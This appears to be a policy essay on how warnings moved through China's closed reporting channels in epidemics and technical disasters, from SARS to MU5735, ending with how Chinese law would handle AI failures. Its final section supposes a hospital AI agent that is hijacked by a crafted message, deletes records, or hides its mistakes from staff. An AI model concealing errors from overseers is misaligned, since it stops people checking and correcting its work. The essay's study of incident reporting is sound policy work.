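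When the health minister repeated this claim at a news conference, Jiang Yanyong, a retired surgeon from the 301 hospital, emailed two television stations and accused the minister of lying. Neither station followed it up, but *Time* magazine obtained the story and published it on its website on 9 April. Pressure also came from the World Health Organization, which had issued a global warning in March and advised travellers to stay away from Guangdong and Hong Kong, and from foreign newspapers, which were attacking the cover-up. But Jiang had inside knowledge of Beijing's military hospitals, which the ministry lacked.

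On 17 April the Politburo Standing Committee warned officials against hiding cases. Provinces now had to report each day's cases by noon the next day, and the media began publishing the numbers. On 20 April the leadership removed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing.

China's leaders could act very fast once they had decided to. The State Council sent inspection teams to 26 provinces to search the records for unreported cases. It also set up a national fund of 2 billion yuan, and the government offered free treatment to patients anywhere in the country. Beijing had 18,000 people in quarantine by 7 May, and almost every village in China was on alert. The epidemic was fading by late May, and the last two patients left a Beijing hospital in August. Huang notes that the cabinet's meeting on 2 April had produced no serious response from lower officials, whereas the party's order of 17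 April mobilised the whole system.

The campaign did not make the reporting honest. Officials had to sign pledges that made them personally responsible for local cases, which gave them a new reason to hide any. Huang describes a pattern of statistics falling after senior leaders demanded fewer cases. The Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Freedom of the Press and the 2002-2003 SARS Outbreak* notes that while the ministry was instructing government departments to report unknown diseases, several local governments were threatening to prosecute internet users who spread "rumors" about SARS.

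SARS infected more than 5,300 people in China and killed 349. Some of these infections and deaths would have happened even without secrecy, since the disease was new and Canada also had trouble controlling it. Secrecy most clearly hurt hospitals outside Guangdong, which had to learn for themselves what doctors there already knew.

### The baby milk of 2008

Melamine, an industrial chemical found in plastics, makes watered-down milk appear to contain more protein than it does. It can also give children kidney stones. The NZ Herald reported that Sanlu, a dairy company in Hebei province, received complaints about its baby formula in March 2008 and recalled some products without telling officials.

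In July 2008 a reporter at *Southern Weekly* was investigating whether milk powder was making babies ill. The paper's news editor, Fu Jianfeng, later wrote on a blog that he had sensed a huge public health disaster coming but could not send anyone to investigate, and that he felt deeply guilty. Human Rights Watch (2008) reported that the authorities had barred the domestic press from covering food safety until the Beijing Olympics were over.

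Sanlu's board learned of the contamination on 2 August, and the same day the company asked officials in Hebei to increase their "control and coordination" of the media. So at least some local officials knew of a problem nearly six weeks before the public did. The central government says it learned only in September. If that is true, it had heard nothing earlier from the province or through internal reports, although internal reports are supposed to carry stories too sensitive to print.

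Three members of Sanlu's board represented Fonterra, a New Zealand dairy company that owned 43% of the firm. Fonterra pressed for a public recall. New Zealand's prime minister, Helen Clark, told reporters that Fonterra had been trying for weeks and that the local authorities "would not do it", according to AsiaNews (2008). Fonterra's chief executive, Andrew Ferrier, argued that going public at once would have been irresponsible and that the company had to work with the Chinese authorities in the normal way. Sanlu began to withdraw products from shops and distributors, but evidence at the later trial of its executives showed that it kept making contaminated products well after 2 August, according to the NZ Herald.

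New Zealand's officials were also slow. The NZ Herald reported that the embassy in China first saw signs of the problem on 14 August but was not required to tell its head office, and that Clark heard about it only on 5 September. After a meeting on 8 September, her government raised the matter with Beijing and asked it to go public. Chinese media broke the story two days later.

New Zealand's government also gave its warning privately, to China's government. The warning succeeded where the local channels had failed because New Zealand's officials did not depend on Hebei's officials for their jobs. Few Chinese companies have a foreign shareholder backed by its government, so it was lucky that this channel was available.

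By mid-September, 580 babies were known to be sick. The final count was close to 300,000, with six deaths. Many of these children had been drinking the milk since well before August, so an announcement on 2 August could not have spared them all, but it would have given parents 39 more days to stop using it.

### Wuhan

After SARS, China built an online system that let hospitals report suspected cases directly to the national disease-control centre and the health ministry. This was a sensible response to what had gone wrong in 2003, because reports no longer had to pass through city and provincial officials who had a reason to stop them.

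Hospitals could report cases directly to Beijing through a software system, but it did not work as intended in Wuhan. Doctors there were treating patients with an unexplained pneumonia in December 2019. The *New York Times* reported in March 2020 that hospitals had deferred to local health officials, who kept cases out of the system, and that the health authorities in Beijing first learned of the outbreak from two internal documents leaked online. The hospitals answered to those local officials, and the software did not prevent them from asking for approval before reporting.

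The Xinhua reporter Liao Jun used an older channel, the confidential report, to warn senior officials of a danger that Liao played down in public dispatches. The internal reporting system seems to have worked as intended in this case.

But one of the public stories also damaged the internal channels. Liao reported that the authorities had arrested eight "rumormongers" for spreading false information. The eight were doctors who had been warning one another about the virus in online chats. According to Kang, the story discouraged others from speaking up and left the central leadership unaware of the disease's spread. Although a reporter can tell leaders that a new disease exists, only doctors can tell them how many patients they are treating and whether nurses are catching it.

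By mid-January 2020 the leaders knew enough to be worried. On 14 January the head of the National Health Commission, Ma Xiaowei, told provincial health officials in a confidential teleconference that the outbreak was the most severe challenge since SARS, according to internal documents obtained by the Associated Press. He also passed on instructions from Xi and other leaders. According to a memo of the meeting, clusters of cases suggested that the virus might be spreading from person to person. The next day the disease-control centre privately began its highest level of emergency response, while the head of its emergency office told television viewers that the risk of sustained human-to-human transmission was low.

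Xi first spoke publicly about the outbreak on 20 January. The same day Zhong Nanshan, a respiratory specialist who became famous during SARS, confirmed on television that the virus was spreading between people. The government closed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million, on 23 January, and within weeks built new hospitals there and brought in tens of thousands of medical staff. As in 2003, the government moved very fast once its top leaders had decided to act.

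The officials who waited had some justification, because they were uncertain how easily the virus spread and used the six days to get test kits and instructions to the provinces. But people in Wuhan spent those days shopping, visiting relatives and travelling for the New Year holiday without knowing they should take care. The Associated Press put the number infected during that time at more than 3,000.

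In a 2020 modelling study in *Nature*, Shengjie Lai and colleagues estimated that China would have had 66% fewer cases by the end of February if it had brought in its restrictions one week sooner, 86% fewer if two weeks sooner, and 95% fewer if three. Each week of delay therefore multiplied the number of cases by between two and three. These estimates are for bringing forward the whole package of restrictions, including the closure of cities, so a public warning on 14 January would not by itself have prevented two-thirds of the cases. It might have prevented many, since people who know about a contagious disease can start avoiding one another before the government orders them to.

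### The four cases side by side

Most of these disasters involved more than one kind of failure, and the main problem could change as events went on.

| Case | Early warning inside the system | When leaders acted decisively | When the public learned | How the warning failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famine, 1959–61 | Telephone reports, April 1958; *Neibu cankao*, January 1959 | October 1960 to early 1961 | Not during the famine | Leaders received reports but kept to their policy; after Lushan, many reports never rose |
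| SARS, 2002–03 | Top-secret report in Guangdong, 27 January 2003 | 17 April 2003 | Partly on 11 February; fully after 17 April | Hospitals elsewhere were left unprepared; Beijing's true figures never rose |
| Melamine, 2008 | Sanlu's request to Hebei officials, 2 August | After New Zealand's approach, 8 September | 10 September | By Beijing's account, the warning never rose above local officials |
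| COVID-19, 2019–20 | Leaked health notices, late December; Liao's confidential report | 20 to 23 January 2020 | 20 January | Many cases never rose; leaders who knew of the danger waited six days to tell the public |

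## Did closed channels give warning of technical disasters?

Doctors in Guangzhou and Wuhan could tell something was wrong because sick people kept arriving. A technical fault, however, can sit in a machine for years without hurting anyone, and perhaps only a few specialists would recognise it. Manufacturers also build many copies of the same machine, so a fault found in one probably exists in others. Someone who can correct the design needs to hear about the fault, and in the meantime so does everyone else who runs the same equipment.

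### What the KGB reported about Chernobyl

The Soviet KGB had informants among the builders of the Chernobyl nuclear power station in northern Ukraine, where construction began in August 1972. Belsat's *Charnobyl was accident waiting to happen from very start* describes 32 declassified KGB documents about the station, some based entirely on those informants' reports. A Ukrainian research centre put many such files online in 2016, and the Wilson Center's *28 Newly Translated Documents on Chernobyl, 1973-1991* (2019) provides a set of them in English.

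On 19 December 1978, Klockko, who ran the KGB's office in the Chernobyl district, alerted superiors to bad building work at the plant (Klockko 1978, *Information about Violations in the Construction of the Chernobyl Atomic Energy Station*). Nine weeks later, Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told the party's Central Committee in Moscow that pillars at the second reactor unit stood out of line, that a deputy director had ordered workers to bury damaged waterproofing, and that the concrete had gaps (Andropov 1979, *KGB Report on Construction Flaws at Chernobyl*). Andropov had also informed the Ukrainian party leadership. He sent the report to Moscow "for purposes of information", without asking for anything.

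The power ministry replied to the report, so the editors' introduction to the English text is a little unfair in saying that the Central Committee filed it away. In the reply, reproduced in ibiblio's *Construction Flaws*, a deputy minister wrote that the station was running successfully and that nothing prevented its further operation. The ministry had also ordered closer monitoring of building work at every nuclear station under construction. So a report from informants at one site led to an instruction covering all of them, although the ministry was vouching for its own project and it's unclear how much the monitoring improved.

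The KGB also worried about the reactors themselves. In *Information about Several Problems in the Use of Atomic Energy Stations*, Samoilov (1983), an officer of the KGB's Moscow branch, named Leningrad, Kursk and Chernobyl as the most dangerous stations in the country. He feared that a main cooling pipe would burst and release radioactive material, since these reactors had no protective shell. Adding one later was practically impossible, and closing three large power stations would have been very expensive, so a reader who took the memo seriously had no cheap remedy to order.

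Samoilov's memo correctly identified a dangerous type of reactor, but it did not predict the accident three years later, which did not begin with a burst pipe. Samoilov did not know about the reactor's most dangerous fault, which reactor engineers found by experiment six months after the memo.

### The fault in the control rods

The best account of what the engineers knew is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), the second report on the disaster by the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers. It reprints the findings of a Soviet commission that reviewed the design documents.

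Chernobyl's reactors were a Soviet type called the RBMK. Operators controlled them by raising and lowering rods that absorb neutrons, the particles that keep a chain reaction going. A length of graphite hung below the absorbing part of most rods. When an operator pulled one of these rods all the way up, the graphite sat in the middle of the reactor core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. When the rod came down again, the graphite first pushed the water out of the bottom of the channel, and the reaction there sped up because graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water. A rod took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

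This mattered little if many rods were already partly in the core, because their absorbing sections began to slow the reaction at once. Operators kept track of this with a figure called the operating reactivity margin, which is roughly the number of rods' worth of absorption still in the core. Research after the accident showed how an emergency shutdown depended on it:

| Margin, in rods | What an emergency shutdown did at first |
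|---|---|
| About 30 | Slowed the reaction strongly |
| About 15 (the permitted minimum) | Slowed it only weakly for six seconds |
| 7 | Sped it up for eight seconds |

Engineers observed the effect in November and December 1983 while starting up two new reactors, one at Ignalina in Lithuania and the other Chernobyl's Unit 4, which later exploded.

The news spread quite well at first. The start-up teams proposed remedies, and the reactor's scientific manager described the effect as extremely dangerous. The chief design engineer informed the other RBMK stations and promised to change the design. He also recommended an interim limit on how many rods operators could pull out completely.

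Neither the design change nor the interim rule took effect. The IAEA advisers wrote that "apparently the matter was forgotten". Many people apparently believed that the conditions in which the effect mattered would never occur. The commission found that the interim rule would have been too weak, since it would still have let the margin fall to between three and five rods.

This warning failed in the second of the three ways, because people with the power to act heard it and did nothing. More honest reporting from Ignalina would not have helped. An independent regulator that could close the reactors until the designers changed the rods might have helped, but the Soviet Union didn't have one.

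Another warning had reached Chernobyl only as a set of rules, without the reason for them. After an accident at the Leningrad station in 1975, the authorities added rules about the margin to the operating instructions. If it fell below 26 rods, the operators needed the chief engineer's permission to continue, and below 15 they had to shut the reactor down. According to a former Chernobyl operator's account in Nuclear Engineering International, staff there and at other stations thought the rules were meant to keep power evenly spread through the core. Nobody had told the staff at Chernobyl what caused the Leningrad accident, so they did not know that a low margin could make the shutdown system itself dangerous.

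Early on 26 April 1986, the staff of Unit 4 ran a test with the margin well below 15. They probably didn't know the figure, because the computer that calculated it took 10 to 15 minutes and was about 50 metres from the control desk. When they shut the reactor down, its power surged and destroyed it. The IAEA's advisers think the falling rods were probably decisive, but they also fault the staff for changing the test on the spot. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months, and UN agencies later estimated that radiation might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the most exposed people.

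### What outsiders found

Soviet leaders soon learned that operators were not the only ones to blame. The National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* collects records of the Politburo's discussions that summer. According to the archive's summary, reproduced by mashupmaster in *Hidden Cold War History*, the head of the government's inquiry told the Politburo on 3 July that RBMK reactors were "potentially dangerous" by design. He wanted the country to stop building them.

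Seven weeks later, Soviet experts presented the accident to an international meeting in Vienna and blamed it almost entirely on the operators. They did not mention the fault in the shutdown system, but they did share a good deal of data. Some foreign analysts could not reproduce the reported power surge in their models, so they looked for a missing cause and worked out that it could have been the rods. Soviet experts acknowledged the rods' effect at another conference in Vienna in 1987.

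This example shows that public disclosure can help even when it is partial and misleading. The foreign analysts had no informants and no access to the Ignalina tests, but they could check whether the official account made sense. However, they were studying a reactor that had already exploded. If the Soviet Union had published the same data in 1983, it's far from certain that anyone abroad would have looked closely enough.

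Engineers' warnings can also fail to get through in an open society. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Engineers at the reactor's manufacturer wrote memos urging the company to warn its other customers. The company still had not warned them by March 1979, when a similar sequence of events partly melted a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

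American power companies then founded an institute to share this kind of experience. It keeps its evaluations of individual plants confidential, so it is also a closed channel, and the industry generally regards it as a success. The institute sends bad news to people running the same equipment, who have a strong reason to read it, whereas the Soviet arrangement mostly sent it up to ministries and design bureaus.

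### The Banqiao dam

In August 1975 the remains of a typhoon stalled over Henan province, and more than a metre of rain fell in three days near the centre of the storm. Early on 8 August the Banqiao dam gave way. In all, 62 dams failed. By the official count, about 26,000 people drowned, while estimates that include later deaths from hunger and disease go as high as 230,000.

Banqiao's designers planned for a once-in-a-thousand-years flood, but they estimated its size from a short rainfall record, and the storm far exceeded their estimate. The closest thing to an early warning came from a hydrologist, Chen Xing, whose story Yi Si tells in a chapter of *The River Dragon Has Come!*, a 1998 collection edited by the journalist Dai Qing. Chen wanted twelve sluice gates for a dam in the area, but his superiors thought this excessive and allowed five. He also objected to the Great Leap Forward practice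 of storing as much water as possible, and he lost his post.

Chen's argument was about how to build dams in general. No known internal report from before the flood identified Banqiao itself as unsafe. The case is therefore weak evidence that the reporting system suppressed a warning, although Chen's treatment is unlikely to have encouraged other engineers to send one.

Warnings that night saved many lives. In Shahedian, just below the dam, officials had evacuated people, and 827 of about 6,000 died. In the neighbouring commune of Wencheng, which was not evacuated, about half of the 36,000 inhabitants died. The storm had cut telephone and telegraph lines, so secrecy was not the main reason Wencheng received no warning.

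After the failure, the government treated the death toll as a state secret until 2005, when it declassified the casualty figures for natural disasters. Engineers did discuss the failure internally, however. At a national meeting on dam safety in November 1975, the water minister, Qian Zhengying, accepted responsibility. Her ministry later raised its flood standards and strengthened other large dams. Closed channels seem to have carried the engineering lesson to the people who could use it, but people living below other dams had no way of knowing they should ask whether theirs needed repair.

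### The Wenzhou train collision

On the evening of 23 July 2011, lightning struck signalling equipment near Wenzhou, on China's east coast. A high-speed train ran into the back of another that had slowed almost to a stop on a viaduct. Forty people died and 172 were injured.

Passengers were posting on Weibo within minutes of the crash. Over the next few days, users shared pictures of excavators burying a wrecked carriage at the site, and many accused the railway ministry of hiding evidence. Propaganda officials told newspapers to keep to positive stories, but some editors ignored them. On 28 July the head of the Shanghai railway bureau acknowledged that a design flaw had kept a signal green when it should have turned red. The premier, Wen Jiabao, visited the site that day and promised an open investigation.

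The State Council published the investigators' report on 28 December. Lightning had blown a fuse in the equipment that sent signals data on whether a section of track was occupied. The equipment should then have defaulted to red, but it kept sending its last reading, which was that the track was clear. The investigators blamed the designers for the flaw, the railway ministry for approving the equipment without proper checks, and railway staff for responding badly after the lightning strike. They listed 54 people for punishment.

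Engineers with access to the equipment found the flaw, not bloggers. Public anger probably made the investigation more independent and got the results published. In August, after complaints that the railway ministry was helping to investigate itself, the government removed the ministry's officials from the team. The ministry also had less freedom to choose an explanation that suited it.

The report doesn't describe any suppressed warning about the equipment, and none has surfaced since. Apparently nobody responsible for testing the equipment had asked what it would do when a fuse blew, and if so, an honest internal channel would have had no warning to pass on.

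The party was paying close attention to the railways that year, but its discipline investigators were looking for bribes. They found them, and in February, five months before the crash, they brought down the railway minister, Liu Zhijun, for corruption. The December report also held Liu partly responsible for the crash, because he had pushed the network to expand so fast.

The government slowed its fastest trains that August, suspended new projects and ordered safety checks across the network. Over the next decade, the high-speed system grew to about 40,000 kilometres without another crash on that scale. This impressive record followed the most public of China's technical investigations.

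### The fuel rods at Taishan

The two reactors at the Taishan nuclear power station in Guangdong were the first of a French design, the EPR, to operate. From October 2020 the concentration of radioactive gases rose in the cooling water of Unit 1, a sign that the metal casing of some fuel rods had cracked.

The plant's Chinese operator, China's nuclear regulator and the French companies involved knew about the problem. The public didn't hear about it until 14 June 2021, when CNN reported that Framatome, the French supplier, had written to the US Department of Energy. In its letter, Framatome warned of an "imminent radiological threat" and accused the Chinese regulator of raising the limits on radiation outside the plant to avoid a shutdown.

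Two days later the regulator replied in public. It estimated that about five of more than 60,000 fuel rods were damaged, which is within the range a reactor can tolerate, and said no radiation had escaped. It said it had approved a limit on gases within the cooling system and had not changed any limit on radiation outside the plant.

The regulator probably described the danger more accurately. Cracked fuel rods are a fairly common problem, and nobody has produced evidence of harm to people nearby. Framatome also had a reason to use strong language. The United States had put the operator's parent company on a trade blacklist, so Framatome needed American permission to provide certain technical help, and an imminent threat was grounds for a quick answer.

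Still, the episode suggests that the engineers and officials in charge had been sharing information reasonably well. They disagreed about what to do. The French shareholder, EDF, said in July that it would have shut down the reactor if the plant had been in France. The Chinese operator shut it down on 30 July and kept it closed for about a year.

EDF was building more EPRs, in France and Britain, and needed to know whether the damage at Taishan came from a bad batch of fuel or from the design. Engineers traced much of it to worn springs that hold the rods in place, and EDF changed some of the fuel for its new reactor at Flamanville, in Normandy. EDF would have learned of the damage without CNN's reporting, because it owned 30% of the plant. A foreign operator with no stake in Taishan, such as the Finnish company about to start its own EPR, had a weaker claim to be told.

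### Flight MU5735

On 21 March 2022 a China Eastern Airlines Boeing 737 flying from Kunming to Guangzhou dived from 29,000 feet into a hillside in Guangxi, killing all 132 people on board. China's aviation regulator, the Civil Aviation Administration, led the investigation, and the US National Transportation Safety Board helped because Boeing had built the aircraft.

International standards ask investigators to aim for a final report within about a year, but China had not published one more than four years after the crash. The regulator also withheld its preliminary report, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China reinforces tight control over plane crash mystery* (2022), and released only a summary. Its last update, in March 2024, reported nothing wrong with the aircraft, the crew's qualifications or the weather. In 2025 the regulator refused a citizen's request for information, saying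 an answer might "endanger national security and social stability", according to Aviation A2Z.

The most important evidence became public through an American law. An email in the NTSB's *MU5735 Files Released Under FOIA* shows that in March 2024 the US investigator in charge warned a Chinese counterpart that the law would soon require the NTSB to release its records. It must do so two years after a foreign crash if no final report has appeared. She would have preferred China to publish the data itself. Fear of Landing's *Fuel Switches in the Cutoff Position on China Eastern flight 5735*, an article on an aviation safety blog, reports that a Chinese citizen requested the files in January 2026 and received them on 29 April.

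The flight data recorder shows that the fuel switches for both engines moved to "cutoff" while the plane was cruising, and the engines then slowed. A pilot has to pull each switch up before moving it, so moving one by accident is very unlikely. The control wheels then swung back and forth. A former US crash investigator told the Associated Press (in a story carried by the San Mateo Daily Journal) that this movement looked like a struggle in the cockpit but was not conclusive. Chen and Broderick note in *NTSB Documents Shed Light On China Eastern Crash* that the American analysis found no technical fault that would explain the crash.

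None of this establishes who moved the switches or why. The data stop at 26,000 feet, where the recorder lost power. Another expert told Regan, in *Flight data bolsters claim China Eastern plane was deliberately crashed in 2022*, that investigators need the cockpit voice recordings to interpret the movements of the controls. American engineers recovered those recordings, sent them to Beijing and kept no copy. The Chinese regulator has denied that the crash was deliberate.

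China had some formal grounds for controlling the release of information. A state that takes part in another country's investigation normally needs that country's consent to publish anything, so that leaks don't prejudice the result. When American newspapers reported in May 2022 that someone in the cockpit had put the plane into its dive, an expert quoted in the state-run Global Times called this a breach of the aviation convention, though the United States had formally registered an exception to the consent rule. The regulator told the same newspaper that it would disclose progress promptly and accurately, which is harder to reconcile with what followed.

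Chinese airlines may have been told more about the crash of MU5735 than the public was. After the crash, the regulator ordered a two-week safety inspection of the whole industry. The Global Times reported that airlines took steps to reduce stress among crews and that China Eastern began requiring three experienced pilots on each flight instead of two. MU5735 had three pilots in the cockpit, but one was an observer with only 556 flying hours. Adding a third experienced pilot makes more sense as a precaution against what another pilot might do than against a mechanical fault. China Eastern may also have simply been cautious because it did not yet know what had happened.

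Airlines elsewhere fly the same aircraft, usually with two pilots, and can't learn from recordings they have never heard. For this reason, the International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, has criticised governments that withhold crash findings, according to Insurance Business' *Chinese authorities accused of cover-up over China Eastern crash*. In a similar case, a Germanwings co-pilot flew an airliner into the Alps in March 2015, killing 150 people, but French investigators published their final report within a year. It recommended clearer rules on when a doctor may break confidentiality about a pilot's mental health, and better support for pilots who risk losing their licence by seeking help.

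### Why was Chinese flying so safe?

Before MU5735, China had gone 4,227 days, or more than eleven and a half years, without a fatal airline accident, according to Global Times' *Airlines, airports, regulators scramble to ferret out flight hidden risks* (2022). A system that routinely lost or suppressed warnings about aircraft would be unlikely to achieve that record in one of the world's largest airline markets.

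Aviation has some advantages over dams and reactors. Chinese airlines mostly fly Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and when one of these has a defect, American or European regulators publish an order to correct it. Chinese regulators can also act faster than foreign ones. In March 2019 China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX the day after the model's second crash in five months, two days before the United States did. Both crashes were public knowledge, and the Chinese government had no design of its own to defend.

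Much of the information also comes from machines. Chinese airlines analyse the data their aircraft record on ordinary flights, so they can find out about a hard landing even if the pilot doesn't report it. This avoids the problem in J. Prefecture, where the people compiling the reports chose what to leave out, but it works only for things that sensors measure.

The Civil Aviation University of China has run a confidential reporting system for aviation since 2004, similar to the one NASA runs in the United States. Pilots, controllers and mechanics can describe a mistake or a hazard without giving their employer a reason to punish them, and analysts remove identifying details before sharing the lesson. NASA puts its reports in a public database. Much less is public about how many reports the Chinese system receives or what has changed because of them, so it is hard to know how much it has contributed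 to the country's aviation safety record.

The regulator seemed dissatisfied with what staff were telling it. On 19 May 2022, two months after the crash, it urged frontline workers to be "willing and dare to be" safety whistleblowers, according to *China seeks airline whistleblowers to highlight safety breaches* (Thomas, 2022). It asked them to report their findings to their airlines, which is difficult for someone whose complaint is about the airline.

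A pilot's state of mind is particularly hard to report. Pilots in many countries hide depression because they could lose their medical certificate, and colleagues who notice may not want to end someone's career on a suspicion. No record has emerged of anyone raising a concern about the crew of MU5735 before the flight, through the confidential system or any other channel.

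## Where would an AI failure be reported today?

Suppose a Chinese company sells hospitals an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, to manage patient records. One of the company's engineers might discover that an attacker could take over the agent by sending it a specially worded message. Or the agent might delete a hospital's records. Or the engineer might notice that the agent hides its mistakes from hospital staff, although nobody has been harmed yet.

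Under Chinese law, the company would have two days to report the security flaw, and the hospital would have a few hours to report the lost records. But it is hard to find a rule that clearly requires anyone to report the hidden mistakes.

### Two days to report a security flaw

Since 1 September 2021, companies that make software or network equipment have had to report security flaws in their own products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021) describes this duty and three others. The company must repair the flaw promptly, alert the maker of any faulty component, and tell customers about the flaw and the remedy if they need to act, for example by installing an update. A company can be fined up to 500,000 yuan if it refuses to comply or if its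 failure to comply has severe consequences.

The report must name the product and version, and describe the flaw and how much damage it could do. The ministry then passes it to two national cybersecurity centres, according to SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards. So the hospitals should hear about the flaw from their supplier, and several government bodies should hear about it too.

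The rule allows much less disclosure to the public. Independent researchers may not publish a flaw before the maker has dealt with it. If they want it published sooner, they must consult the maker and report to the industry and police ministries, which then handle publication. During major national events, researchers need police approval to publish even flaws the maker has already fixed. They may not share unpublished details with anyone abroad except the maker.

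Some of this secrecy is sensible. Publishing a flaw before a fix exists helps attackers, and researchers in other countries also normally give the maker time to fix it first. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) distinguish security, which protects an AI system from outsiders, from safety, which protects people from the system. They argue that sharing information about security flaws carries risks, whereas sharing information about safety hazards is critical to learning from them. A hospital that knows its AI agent hides mistakes can check the agent's work, while a criminal could do little with that knowledge.

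Chinese officials might also want to use a security flaw rather than have it fixed. The Strategist's *How China is using network vulnerabilities to boost its cyber capabilities* says the government encourages companies to send flaws to other state databases as well as the ministry's. An Atlantic Council study, quoted in Duo's *How Security Flaws Became a National Resource in China*, found that the rule gives the Ministry of State Security access to flaws it would not otherwise have seen. One foreign company told the study's researchers that it reported its own flaws but heard nothing back about flaws others had found in its products. It also noticed a "significant decrease" in reports from China.

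### What happened to Alibaba Cloud

The best-known test of the rule came within three months. Log4j is free software that thousands of other programs use to record what they are doing. On 24 November 2021 Chen Zhaojun, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud, emailed the volunteers who maintain it at the Apache Software Foundation to report a flaw. An attacker could take over a computer by getting Log4j to record a specially written line of text. American analysts later gave the flaw the highest possible severity score.

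Apache's volunteers work publicly, so anyone could see their repairs. On 9 December a Chinese security company posted about the flaw on WeChat, and Chen alerted Apache, which rushed out the repaired version the next day. According to the Chinese government, Alibaba told the industry ministry on 13 December, 19 days after Chen's first email. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel set up by the US government, reconstructed this timeline in 2022.

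On 22 December Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud from a partnership for sharing information about cyber threats. Reuters' *China regulator suspends cyber security deal with Alibaba Cloud* says the company was accused of failing to report the flaw promptly. The ministry would reconsider after six months, depending on the company's internal reforms. The South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, described the offence as failing to tell the government first.

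But the rule required companies to report flaws in their own products, and Log4j belonged to Apache. Cybersecurity Help's *Chinese authorities suspend deal with Alibaba for failing to report Log4j flaw* points out that the rule only "encourages" reports of flaws in other people's software. The American board asked the Chinese government about the penalty but got no answer, and found no official public explanation. It feared that the case would deter researchers from reporting flaws to the people who can fix them.

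The ministry's complaint was reasonable, because it is responsible for China's networks and heard from Alibaba three days after the repair was public. Still, Chen told the people who most needed to know, since only Apache could repair Log4j. If officials in Beijing had heard first, they could at most have told Chinese companies to prepare. The board found no evidence that anyone had attacked computers through the flaw before 9 December, apart from activity that looked like tests of Chen's demonstration.

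Apache did not know who used Log4j, and AI developers can have the same problem. Chinese companies release many of their models for anyone to download and adapt. A developer can't privately warn users it doesn't know about, so it would need a public announcement to reach them all.

### Hours to report an incident

If the agent deletes the hospital's records, a different set of rules applies. The Cyberspace Administration's measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents took effect on 1 November 2025. They cover anyone who owns or runs a network in China or provides services through one, and CBL Translations' *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures* gives the full text in English. The deadlines are very short:

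| Who has the incident | Who must hear first | Deadline | Time allowed for passing graver incidents to national authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators of critical infrastructure | The agency that protects their sector, and the police | 1 hour | 30 minutes |
| Central government bodies and their affiliates | Their own department's cyberspace office | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Everyone else | The provincial cyberspace office | 4 hours | 1 hour |

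Official guidelines sort incidents into four levels, and organisations don't have to report the lowest. Huld (2025), in *Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules in Effect November 1*, lists the thresholds for the other three. An incident needs to cross only one of them, and these are some of the simplest:

| Level | People whose daily services it affects | People whose data leaks | Direct loss |
|---|---|---|---|
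| Relatively serious | Over 100,000 | Over 1 million | Over 5 million yuan |
| Serious | Over 1 million | Over 10 million | Over 20 million yuan |
| Extremely serious | Over 10 million | Over 100 million | Over 100 million yuan |

If losing the records cost an ordinary hospital 6 million yuan, it would have four hours to tell the provincial cyberspace office. It could report the basic facts first and send the rest, including a preliminary view of the cause, within 24 hours. Within 30 days of resolving the incident, it would have to submit a full analysis of the causes, who was responsible and what it had learned. But the province has to inform Beijing only about the two more serious levels of incident, so this report might go no further than the province.

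The measures include some good ways to encourage honest reporting. Organisations and staff who took proper precautions and reported on time may be punished less or not at all, while those who hide or lie about an incident that causes serious harm face heavier penalties. Anyone can report through a hotline, 12387. The hospital's contracts must also require its technical suppliers to tell it about incidents, so the AI company could not lawfully keep quiet if it noticed the deletion first.

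The measures don't provide for publishing reports. The hospital may have to inform its patients, because China's privacy law requires organisations to notify people when the leak, alteration or loss of their personal data could harm them. But the measures don't require anyone to warn other hospitals that use the same agent. Those hospitals might hear from the supplier if the cause was a security flaw, or from officials who chose to tell them.

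The measures define an incident as harm to networks, information systems or data that adversely affects the country, society or economy. A fault can cause an incident as well as an attack, so the measures would cover many AI failures that cause an outage. They fit less well when the system runs smoothly but gives bad answers. If a bank's program wrongly refused 50,000 loans, the bank's network and data could be unharmed. The agent that hides its mistakes raises the same problem, and it hasn't crossed any of the thresholds so far.

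### Rules written for AI

Since August 2023, China has also had rules for generative AI services, which produce text, images or other content, when they are offered to the public in China. Providers that discover illegal content must promptly stop it, report it to the authorities, and correct the cause, for example by retraining the model. The rules don't set a deadline in hours. Providers must also give users a way to complain and publish how they handle complaints, but they don't have to publish the complaints.

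The term "illegal content" indicates what the authorities most want reported. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, describe control of politically sensitive content as the main motive for China's binding AI rules so far. A chatbot insulting the party would clearly be reportable, but one giving a nurse the wrong dose probably wouldn't be, unless its answer also broke some other rule. A company testing an agent in its own offices isn't offering it to the public.

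The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, mentions AI for the first time. Its new Article 20 commits the state to support AI research and "strengthens risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision", in the translation in Haynes Boone's *Strictest Amendment to China's Cyber Security Law in Effect*. The article gives officials a mandate to look for AI risks but creates no new duty for companies to report AI failures. The amendment does raise the penalties for breaching older duties. An operator of critical infrastructure that neglects its security obligations can now be fined up to 10 million yuan if the results are especially grave, ten times the old maximum (Library of Congress, 2026, *China: Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect*).

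Version 2.0 of the *AI Safety Governance Framework* is the document that comes closest to addressing the hidden-mistakes problem, but it is not binding. Two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration published it in September 2025, with help from universities, laboratories and companies including Alibaba and Huawei. It discusses humans losing control of AI systems and recommends "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, it also calls for complaint channels and for countries to share information about AI threats. It does not specify whom the engineer should call. That could change fairly soon, since Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does. A plan for the necessary standards came within four months of the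 framework's first version.

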